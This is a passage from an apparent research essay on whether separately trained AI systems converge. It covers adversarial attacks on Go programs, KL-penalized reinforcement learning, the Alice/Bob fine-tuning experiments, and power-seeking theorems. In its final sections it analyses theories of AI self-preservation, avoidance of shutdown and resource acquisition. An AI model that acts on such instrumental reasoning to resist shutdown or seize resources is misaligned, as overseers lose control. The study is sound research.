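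The researchers then ran the adversary, without further training, against two other self-play programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a novice would normally have almost no chance against either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search predicted its opponent's moves as if the opponent were still KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used it to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

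Separately trained Go programs share a mistake that people rarely make, probably in positions that seldom arise when such programs play themselves. This does not follow from the argument, although it is consistent with the fourth step. The hundred copies of BERT also made the same mistake as one another on unfamiliar passive sentences, but unlike the Go programs, they had all started from the same pretrained weights.

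Some weaknesses are not shared even between networks from different stages of KataGo's training. Before finding the ring weakness, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that tricked KataGo into ending the game too early when it played without search. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against the newest network, but as it specialized, its win rate against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training fell to around 22%. The ring weakness applies unusually widely, though the low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that the details of exploiting it still differ between programs.

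### Architecture, self-play or the game itself

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, says the weakness more likely comes from a property the programs share than from a separate cause in each. The first suspected cause was their architecture, since all of them probably used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from neighboring points on the board.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, proposed that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe that fails on some larger groups. For example, a network might count the empty points next to a group by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works along a line or a branching shape, but around a ring the total can return to its starting stone, and the network then counts the same points again. In a comment under the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman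 Go AIs*, Wu noted that KataGo solves similar problems when there is no large ring and consistently fails when there is one.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether convolution was responsible for the mistake. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. The program learned only from its own games and, with enough search, reached the level of top human players. The original adversary had never trained against a transformer, but it still won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. After further training against the program, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The mistake therefore does not require convolution, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other architecture would avoid it.

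Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that practices only against itself faces an opponent that misjudges the same positions. If neither side detects that a ring of stones is in danger, neither tries to capture it, so the misjudgment does not lose the program any games and training does not correct it. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all follow the AlphaZero method, so they would all have this problem. But the cause may also lie in deep learning more generally, a possibility that Tseng and colleagues leave open.

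The game may also contribute by making large rings rare between strong players. It cannot be the whole explanation, because people play the same game and easily learn to defend a ring. Perhaps the game determines which positions are missing from training, but how the programs play those positions depends on the learning method.

Testing a network trained only to predict moves in human games would help separate these explanations. If it also misjudged rings, the mistake would not require self-play. If it judged them correctly, self-play would be a more likely cause, although the human games might also contain more examples of rings.

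### Attempts to train the mistake away

If the programs fail only because they rarely meet such positions, training on more of them should solve the problem. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The new networks defended well against the original adversary, but it started winning again each time researchers trained it further. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues, and *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research institute FAR.AI on the later experiments.

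| KataGo network | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate after further training |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The networks faced different adversaries, so the higher rates in later rows do not mean that KataGo became easier to beat. More search helped both 2023 networks.

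Tseng and colleagues also tried much more adversarial training. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against an adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary, and the rest were self-play. KataGo usually learned to beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games. Even with 65,536 visits, the final version still lost 42% of games to the last adversary, which had been trained to exploit it.

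A newly trained adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, beat the final version in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo. It too won by capturing rings, but their shapes differed from those KataGo had trained on. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defense against one did not reliably work against the next.

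Rarity therefore cannot be the whole explanation. KataGo saw many rings and learned to handle particular versions without learning the general rule, which suggests that something about how these networks learn makes the rule hard to find. If self-play is responsible, the shared mistake is evidence mainly about programs trained that way. But a more general bias of deep learning could also affect text-trained models. Part of the similarity among those models would then have a cause that is also present in outcome-driven training, so their similarity would be better evidence about systems trained on outcomes than the argument allows.

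### Exact rewards and complete feedback

Programs trained on chess or Go are more likely to converge on similar policies than AI agents trained on most other tasks. The rules define the result of every finished game exactly, and both players see the whole board. A program can also play millions of games against an opponent that exploits many of its mistakes, which rules out policies that might earn full reward in a less demanding task.

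An agent that repairs software may only have to pass a set of tests, which many different repairs can do. The tests may also miss faults that matter to users. Splits like the one in the Ruy Lopez should therefore be more common in software repair, unless the agents share something else that favors one solution.

Shared mistakes could also be common among agents doing ordinary work, and harder to notice than in Go. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited its weakness before they trained a program to search for one. Few agents in ordinary work face an opponent that searches so persistently for their errors.

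## Reinforcement learning that starts from a text-trained model

Language models begin reinforcement learning with weights trained on human text, whereas the Hanabi, chess and Go programs began with random weights and learned only from scored games. Many policies may still maximize the reward, but runs that start from the same text-trained model share an initial bias toward some of them. How similar the finished models are depends partly on how much of this starting point remains after reinforcement learning.

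### How a penalty restores a single optimum

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the reference policy gives answer $y$ to some prompt, $\pi(y)$ the probability under the model in training, and $r(y)$ the reward. With a KL penalty, training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. The probabilities must add up to 1, so *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

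$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the optimal policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as an update of beliefs. The reference policy is the prior, and the exponential of the reward is the evidence.

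*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) rewrites the objective as $J(\pi) = \beta\,[\log Z - D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)]$. This form shows that $\pi^*$ is the only optimum, for the same reason that the prediction loss has a single minimum. The penalty turns reward maximization back into matching a target distribution, which is now the reference policy reweighted by the reward.

Suppose a base model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 60%. Either solution gets a reward of 1, and a wrong answer gets 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula multiplies the weight of each correct solution by $e^2 \approx 7.39$, which gives weights of 2.217, 0.739 and 0.600. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the second row of the table.

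| Policy | Algebra | Geometry | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Optimum with $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | below 0.0001 |
| Optimum without a penalty | any share | the rest | 0 |

Algebra remains three times as common as geometry, however small $\beta$ is. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches Dymetman's filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed. Without the penalty, every split between the two solutions earns full reward, as *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves for any set of correct answers. The walkers on the three-by-three board had the same freedom.

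Two runs with the same base model, reward and $\beta$ therefore have the same optimum. If another company's base model preferred geometry by three to one, its optimum would too. Correct answers from the two companies' models would use the same method 37.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for two models that share a preference. Training changes neither figure, so the penalty preserves whatever agreement or disagreement the base models had. This holds only for prompts that occur in training, because training computes the reward and the penalty only on those prompts.

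### Why a weak penalty may not hold

The penalty does little to preserve less common solutions when $\beta$ is small. In the example, always using algebra increases the divergence from the base model by $\ln(4/3) \approx 0.29$ nats compared with the filtered model. This increases the penalty by 0.14 points of reward with $\beta = 0.5$, but by only 0.0003 with $\beta = 0.001$. With the smaller $\beta$, a policy that abandoned geometry would have a higher penalized reward if this made it correct even 0.03 percentage points more often.

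Dymetman argues that this trade-off will often arise, because a network can easily memorize one correct answer, but keeping every correct answer in its original proportion can be hard or even impossible for it. In his example, a sequence has three tokens from a vocabulary of three and is correct if its last token equals its first. His model chooses each token by looking only at the previous one, so it cannot check this rule directly. With $\beta = 0.2$, training puts 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it puts 97% on just one of them. The filtered model would give about 49% to the six correct sequences that mix tokens. At small $\beta$, training collapsed similarly even when the model could represent the filtered model exactly.

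The direction of the divergence also matters, because the penalty averages over the new model's answers. It therefore does not directly penalize the model for dropping valid answers that the reference policy gave (*ARMOR*, 2026), whereas the prediction loss does penalize a model for dropping a continuation that people use. As a result, two models slightly short of the optimum can differ more after penalized reinforcement learning than after pretraining.

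*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalties with $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.3 on a model with half a billion weights. On the PantryPlan task, the strongest penalty kept the variety of solutions at 0.931 on the study's scale, close to the starting model's 0.91. A method that rehearses correct solutions from earlier in training scored 0.557. The penalized model also solved slightly more problems at least once in eight attempts, 82.5% compared with 79.7%. On a mathematical task, however, this success rate was only 20.7% with the same penalty, compared with 81.6% with rehearsal. A penalty strong enough to preserve the starting preferences can also prevent the model from learning the task.

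Some developers therefore weaken or remove the anchor. Dymetman notes that some recent work advocates dropping the penalty because it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. In one stage of its experiments, *ARMOR* replaces the initial reference policy with the best model so far. If training reached the exact optimum each time, $n$ rounds with a new reference each round would apply the exponential factor $n$ times, so five rounds with $\beta = 0.5$ would have the same effect as one with $\beta = 0.1$. The three-to-one ratio would stay the same, but the model could move much farther from its starting point.

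### How an initial lead grows

Training without a penalty does not choose among equally good policies at random. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze a model that mixes several fixed policies, choosing policy $i$ with probability $w_i$. These weights come from adjustable numbers $\eta_i$ through $w_i = e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$. If policy $i$ earns an expected reward of $r_i$ and the whole mixture earns $\bar r$, gradient ascent changes the numbers at the rate

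$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

The weights of all policies with less than the highest reward shrink to zero. For two policies $i$ and $j$ that share the highest reward $r^*$, subtracting one rate from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar r).$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever policy $i$ is ahead and some worse policy still has weight, so gradient ascent keeps increasing any initial lead. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes this effect for two actions, and the argument here proves it for this kind of mixture.

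In the algebra example, algebra starts with three times the weight of geometry. Under these equations, the ratio rises to about 6 to 1 when the model is correct 83% of the time, which is its accuracy at the penalized optimum with $\beta = 0.5$. It reaches 8 to 1 at 90% accuracy and 24 to 1 at 99%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward a single outcome, which a KL penalty only counteracts, to the goal of maximizing expected reward.

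When training increases the lead of the solution a model already prefers, runs that start with the same preference become more alike and runs that start with opposite preferences become less alike, as in the example of the river and the thief. If two solutions start nearly equally likely, chance in the sampled attempts can decide which one pulls ahead.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues then built language models that behave like such mixtures. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on example answers from two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt begins with "Distribution: A" and refuses if it begins with "Distribution: B". Bob does the reverse. The questions under the two labels are identical. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

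Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correct answers on 480 prompts with label A. After this training, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy, averaged over five seeds, rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on label B. Training on label B instead made the model answer as Bob and produced the opposite result.

The researchers measured accuracy using the model's single most probable output, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters, so accuracy did not double along with Alice's share. In a preliminary check with ordinary sampling, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

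The runs ended up refusing on label B, although the reward on label A does not determine what the model does there. Their shared starting model had linked good answers on A to refusals on B, so selecting for good answers also selected for refusals. A common origin can therefore make runs agree off-distribution, even on behavior that nobody wanted. Training the same starting model on different tasks can also produce opposite behavior on identical questions.

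Barzdukas and colleagues also tested what happens when two policies earn the same reward. The labels were now the years 2024 to 2027, and each of three characters answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. The fine-tuning examples came 80% from the character with the 2024 cutoff, 15% from the 2025 character and 5% from the 2026 character. Training then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled 2025. The 2025 and 2026 characters both answer these, so the reward favors neither, but the 2025 character started three times as common and ended with 81% of the answers. Its lead over the 2026 character therefore grew to at least four to one, as the equation predicts. The tie mattered because only the 2026 character answers questions labeled 2026. After a second round of training on that year, the 2026 character gave 96% of the answers. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at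 zero throughout because no character answered them.

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built these models to show that such failures are possible, so the results do not show how often they happen in ordinary training. They found the same pattern in three other models with up to 27 billion weights. It also appeared when the policies differed in reasoning language instead of a name. One policy reasoned in English and answered on label A, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered on label B. Rewarding correct answers on B made the model always reason in Chinese there, although the reward did not depend on language.

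### How far training moves a model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point, even without a penalty for moving away. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with three billion weights, on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning across dozens of training settings. Among models with similar scores on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning retained much more of their earlier ability.

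To find the cause, they compared four training methods on the science questions. Training on the model's own answers changed the model less than training on outside answers, whether or not the method also penalized wrong answers. Training on its own answers can reinforce only those the model already gives with some probability, while outside examples can pull it toward answers it would almost never give.

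Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training with a 0-or-1 reward reaches the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. In the algebra example, that policy is the filtered model, with its three-to-one ratio. This is compatible with the growing lead in Barzdukas and colleagues' mixture because the two proofs assume different updates. Shenfeld and colleagues treat training as repeatedly keeping the correct samples and refitting the policy to them, which multiplies the weight of every correct answer by the same factor. In the mixture, each step also depends on a policy's current weight, so the leading policy gains more.

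A small experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests that actual training falls between these cases. The network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any label with the right parity counted as correct, so many policies could earn full reward. Reinforcement learning stayed fairly close to the starting network, but supervised training on the closest perfect policy, calculated separately, preserved more of the network's earlier ability.

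Runs that stay close to the starting model can differ only by a limited amount. Pinsker's inequality applies again, with the starting model in place of the human distribution. If two runs each move $\varepsilon$ nats from the starting model on some prompt, the probabilities they give to any set of answers differ by at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. This bound becomes useless once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5. By Dymetman's formulas, a model that becomes always correct must move at least $-\ln A$ nats, where $A$ is its initial chance of being correct. That is 0.92 nats in the algebra example and 6.9 for a problem the starting model solves once in a thousand attempts. Learning to solve hard problems therefore requires moves large enough that two runs could end up with entirely different solutions.

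The evidence that reinforcement learning moves models less is also limited to fairly small models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirmed that it changed models less than supervised fine-tuning and caused less forgetting, but the correlation between change and forgetting was only 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. Shenfeld and colleagues say the relationship is unknown at the scale of the most advanced models. They also measured each model's distance from its starting point, not the distance between separate runs.

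### Solutions the base model lacked

If RLVR only selects among solutions that the base model already produces, runs that start from the same base model all select from the same set of solutions. Researchers test whether RLVR is limited in this way by counting the problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, a measure called pass@k for $k$ attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in 256 attempts about 92% of the time, so pass@256 can detect solutions that the model rarely gives.

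*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raised models' success rate on a single attempt but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. The base models also assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' lines of reasoning. The paper concludes that RLVR made models sample existing solutions more efficiently without giving them new ones. Training on another model's solutions often extended the range of problems a model could solve.

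Later work suggests that the totals hide some new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable fraction became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the overall pass@256 did not show the gain. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

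*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a similar gain for a model that navigates mazes from images. The base model never solved a maze with two or more turns, even in 512 attempts, but after RLVR it solved about 10% of the mazes with two turns. These results don't justify the paper's conclusion that the base model contained no valid solutions at all, because for any single maze, 512 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.6%. The penalized optimum also gives zero probability to any answer that has zero probability under the reference policy, but it can make an extremely rare answer common, since the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is already about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

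These results weaken the idea that training runs all draw on a fixed, shared set of solutions. They don't show that separate runs add different solutions, because each study compares a trained model with its base model rather than with another run. A drop in pass@256 could make two runs more or less alike, depending on whether they lost the same solutions.

### Random rewards and random seeds

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so training with them can show what the starting model contributes. Earlier studies found that random rewards sometimes improve language models at mathematics, but researchers disagreed about whether the gains came from the training algorithm or from test problems that had leaked into the pretraining data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems, so leaked answers are unlikely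 to explain all of the gains.

Two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 7B trained on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. One checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after five billion tokens of more specialized text.

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint in training | Starting accuracy | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
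|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint improved more with either set of answers, so the result depended on the starting model as well as on the answers and rewards. The starting model also matters when rewards are not random. In another comparison, Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, and two OLMo checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. A text-trained model therefore has tendencies that affect reinforcement learning but do not show up in its initial accuracy.

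The same table also shows that chance led to a wide range of outcomes, even from a shared starting point. The later checkpoint gained only 4.5 points on average when trained on the earlier checkpoint's answers, but one run gained 66.5. Random rewards probably exaggerate this spread, because a reward for correct answers would push every run toward higher accuracy.

Seeds can also matter when the reward is informative. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write out its reasoning and then decide whether to join a conversation or stay silent. They tested whether the decision depended on that reasoning by cutting off its second half or replacing the reasoning with neutral filler. If more decisions stayed the same with half of the original reasoning than with filler, the content of the reasoning had mattered. The difference between the two rates of unchanged decisions was 0.126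 in the original model.

Mendi and Bent rewarded correct decisions in three runs that differed only in their seed. The difference was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110. Each value was statistically significant within its run, so a researcher with only one run could have concluded that the difference was positive or negative, depending on the seed. In three other runs, they also gave a bonus when truncating the reasoning changed the decision, and the differences were 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063.

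The argument predicts this pattern. The reward for correct decisions does not determine how much a model relies on its reasoning, and runs that began from the same weights differed on this. When the reward included a related quantity, the runs at least agreed on the sign. Three seeds per reward are too few to establish that the bonus caused the agreement, and Mendi and Bent found more variation between runs than between the two rewards. Still, they provide the kind of measurements that roon's anecdote about OpenAI's models lacks.

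### What more reinforcement learning would change

A shared starting point probably explains much of why language models remain similar after the reinforcement learning they receive today. Whether it will continue to do so depends on how the reward treats the behaviors in question. Under the penalized optimum, the ratio between two answers $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

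If the rewards are equal, the model keeps the same ratio. Suppose instead that geometry earns 0.01 more than algebra, perhaps because the developer slightly favors short answers. With $\beta = 0.5$, this difference multiplies geometry's relative weight by 1.02, and algebra remains much more likely. With $\beta = 0.001$, the same difference multiplies that weight by about 22,000, and geometry becomes dominant. As the penalty weakens, preferences learned from text increasingly matter only when rewards are almost equal.

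Broader outcome training would add more such differences in reward. Models from companies that scored the same things would then become alike for a new reason, as the Off-Belief Learning agents did in Hanabi. Their shared behavior need not resemble anything in human text. Models from companies that scored slightly different things could diverge even if their base models behaved alike. Training on more tasks would also leave runs with the same reward less room to differ, as wider coverage did on the three-by-three board.

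Habits that no reward measures, such as a preferred metaphor, should last longer. But *Why2Speak* suggests that unrewarded features can drift apart between seeds, and longer training gives them more time to do so. If training makes the initially favored option even more likely, that would limit the drift where the starting model clearly favors one option, but not where its options are almost equally likely.

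Most of the experiments with language models used short training runs. Mao and colleagues used 500 updates, Mendi and Bent used 150 iterations with 16 prompts each, and the reinforcement learning that selected Alice used 480 prompts. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, companies now use far more computation for reinforcement learning, so these results are better evidence that the influence of a shared starting point lasts through brief training than that it lasts through the longest commercial runs. Developers also start from different base models, which already tended to produce different metaphors for time.

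## Whether instrumental pressure makes outcome optimizers alike

Even if long reinforcement learning erased every tendency that models had learned from text, separately trained agents might still behave alike, because some things, such as staying in operation and having resources, help with almost any goal. This thesis, called instrumental convergence, is the main reason to doubt that outcome-trained systems will differ as much as the number of reward-optimal policies suggests.

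### Drives and instrumental reasons

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He expected goal-seeking systems to try to improve themselves, keep others from modifying their goals, avoid harm and acquire resources. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, makes the case for self-protection in one sentence about a robot that aims to play good chess. The robot plays no chess while it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. This reasoning does not require a fear of death or any other human instinct.

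The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental values, which help it achieve something else. He argues that some instrumental values would be useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

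Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be paired with more or less any final goal. One agent might want to calculate the decimals of pi and another to count the grains of sand on an island. Both could benefit from more computers, but they may have little else in common.

Bostrom also describes three ways to predict what goals a very intelligent system would pursue. A prediction can draw on a goal its designers succeeded in giving it, human motives it inherited, or instrumental reasons that may be clear even when its final goal is unknown. By inheritance he meant copying an individual human brain, which imitation pretraining loosely resembles. If reinforcement learning erased what a model had inherited from text, its instrumental reasons would remain. Convergence due to instrumental reasons therefore does not depend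 on shared text, and similarity among text-trained models is not evidence for it.

The instrumental convergence thesis predicts only a limited kind of similarity. Bostrom says we can predict which instrumental values an agent would pursue, but not the specific actions it would take.

### A dead end and a hub

A small example shows how different goals can favor the same action. An agent first moves either to an end state or to a hub that leads to three other end states. It stays forever in whichever end state it reaches and earns only that state's reward. The four end states' rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, so ties have zero probability.

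Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are behind the hub, so a patient agent should enter the hub under three-quarters of the reward functions. Among those reward functions, each of the three end states behind the hub has the highest reward equally often.

Two agents whose reward functions are drawn separately take the same first step with probability $(3/4)^2 + (1/4)^2 = 5/8$, but they end in the same state only a quarter of the time. Adding more end states behind the hub makes the agents more likely to take the same first step and less likely to end in the same state.

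| Ends behind the hub | Reward functions that favor the hub | Two agents take the same first step | Two agents reach the same end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 82% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 98% | 1% |

When a first step keeps more options open, more agents choose it, but they differ more in what they do afterward.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the most reward an agent can expect from state $s$ under reward function $R$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. The power of a state is

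$$\operatorname{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The formula subtracts the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't control, and then averages over reward functions. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the dead end has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw, and the hub 0.75, the average of the best of three draws. Entering the hub therefore counts as seeking power, though it need not involve control over anyone.

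### When one set of options contains a copy of another

In the theorem from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, "most reward functions" means most of the ways to reassign a reward function's values among the states. The theorem holds for any starting reward function and does not require independent draws. If the four end states have rewards of 10, 7, 4 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign those rewards to the states. The 10 falls on the dead end in 6 of these and behind the hub in the other 18.

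The theorem applies when one set of options contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns every outcome in the smaller set into an outcome in the larger one. In the example, swapping the dead end with any end behind the hub is enough. The same swap turns any reward function that favors the dead end into one that favors the hub, and it never turns two different functions into the same one. Therefore, at least as many reward functions favor the hub as favor the dead end.

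For agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time, an outcome is the long-run fraction of time that the agent spends in each state. The theorem also requires that the outcomes being compared share no states with any other outcome that could be uniquely optimal.

The paper applies this result to shutdown, which it represents as a state the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in several other states instead, most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, most also favor steering away from a ghost, although few of them resemble the game's usual score. But the result is not specific to shutdown. In the hub example, three-quarters of reward functions favor avoiding the dead end, and the same fraction favors avoiding any other given end. Agents with different reward functions therefore tend to avoid any particular end, but they don't tend to choose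 the same one.

### Agents that fall short of the optimum

Real training rarely produces optimal policies, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions. The extension requires the decision process to be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

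Let $\theta$ stand for those settings, such as the reward assigned to each outcome, and let $p(L\mid\theta)$ and $p(S\mid\theta)$ be the probabilities that the agent chooses from a larger set $L$ and a smaller set $S$. Suppose that whenever the agent favors $S$, there are $n$ different ways to rearrange its settings so that it favors $L$, and that these never produce the same result twice. Then, among all the rearrangements of any $\theta$,

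$$\#\{\theta' : p(L\mid\theta') > p(S\mid\theta')\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta' : p(L\mid\theta') < p(S\mid\theta')\}.$$

In the hub example, swapping the dead end's reward with that of each of the other three ends in turn gives $n = 3$ and the familiar three-to-one ratio. An agent can meet the condition without maximizing anything. For example, a device meets it if it goes to the dead end when its setting is 1 and to the hub when its setting is 2 through 6. A device that always goes to the dead end does not, because no setting can redirect it.

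Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to training algorithms, using the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player explores rooms and collects items. The DQN algorithm explores too poorly to find a way out of the first room, so no choice of item rewards would train an agent to leave. Suppose a better algorithm can reach a sword several rooms away. If its agent stays in the first room because a key there earns more than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes the agent leave.

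Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, and conclude that "increasingly retargetable agents make increasingly similar instrumental decisions". This is the strongest form of the counterargument, because it implies that agents will become more alike as training improves, whatever data they started from. Turner and Tadepalli describe extending this to advanced real-world agents as speculation, since it assumes that different rewards would give the agents different internal goals.

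### Many rewards or many policies for one reward

These theorems compare agents with different reward functions, whereas the argument about reward-optimal policies concerns separate runs that share one reward function. A tendency across reward functions therefore does not determine how much those runs can differ. In a forum exchange about the theorems, Jannes Elstner accepted a related point, that Turner's work shows that most agents drawn from a certain collection would seek power, which is weaker than showing that a particular agent is likely to.

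In the hub example, D is the dead end and A, B and C are the other ends. For a single reward function, the variety among optimal policies depends on which ends tie for the highest reward.

| Ends with the highest reward | First step | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hub | A |
| A and B | Hub | A or B |
| D and A | Either | D or A |
| All four | Either | Any |

In the second row, instrumental pressure makes all optimal policies take the same first step, because they cannot earn the full reward without entering the hub. In the last two rows, it does not restrict the first step.

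The three-by-three board shows how much a necessary resource can narrow the set of optimal policies. Suppose the bottom-right corner gives a reward only if the walker has picked up a key, and the walker must still arrive in four moves. With the key in the center, four of the six routes work, and the number of optimal policies falls from 1,536 to 1,024. With the key in the top-right corner, only one route works, and 256 policies remain. Every optimal walker then visits the same five cells in the same order, but its policy can specify any action in the four cells it never enters.

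Long tasks are more likely to require an agent to keep or acquire particular resources. Suppose an agent spends weeks on a software project that it cannot finish without its computers, and it can influence whether it keeps access to them. Training on many such projects would push agents from separate runs toward protecting that access. An agent that answers a question in one minute, with everything it needs supplied, would not face this pressure. Agents that all need money may still earn it in different, equally rewarded ways.

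Situations that never arise in training require a separate argument, because no reward is calculated for them. Alexander Turner, the lead researcher on both theorems, has warned against assuming that trained agents pursue their reward. He and Tadepalli explain that rewards change a network's weights, and therefore how it generalizes, but do not guarantee that it will try to maximize reward in new situations.

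If training does produce agents with goals, their behavior may vary much less off-distribution. A walker that aims to reach the corner as fast as possible from any cell must follow one of the 16 policies that always take a shortest route. Learning that goal narrows the set of possible policies as much as training from every cell would.

Separate runs might also learn different goals that all earn full reward during training. Those goals would resemble the different reward functions in the theorems. If they were spread evenly over the four end states, three-quarters of the agents would enter the hub the first time they encountered it. One reward could thus produce agents that pursue different goals by similar means. This requires that the agents plan for their goals in new situations and that the goals not favor the dead end. A shared pretrained starting point or a feature of the reward could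 make one goal much more common than the rest, in which case the 3:1 ratio would no longer hold.

### Gallow's random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that Bostrom's statement combines the claim that resources or power would be useful to have with the claim that pursuing them is rational. Only the second claim predicts behavior. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he does not try to become a billionaire because that would take too much time and might fail.

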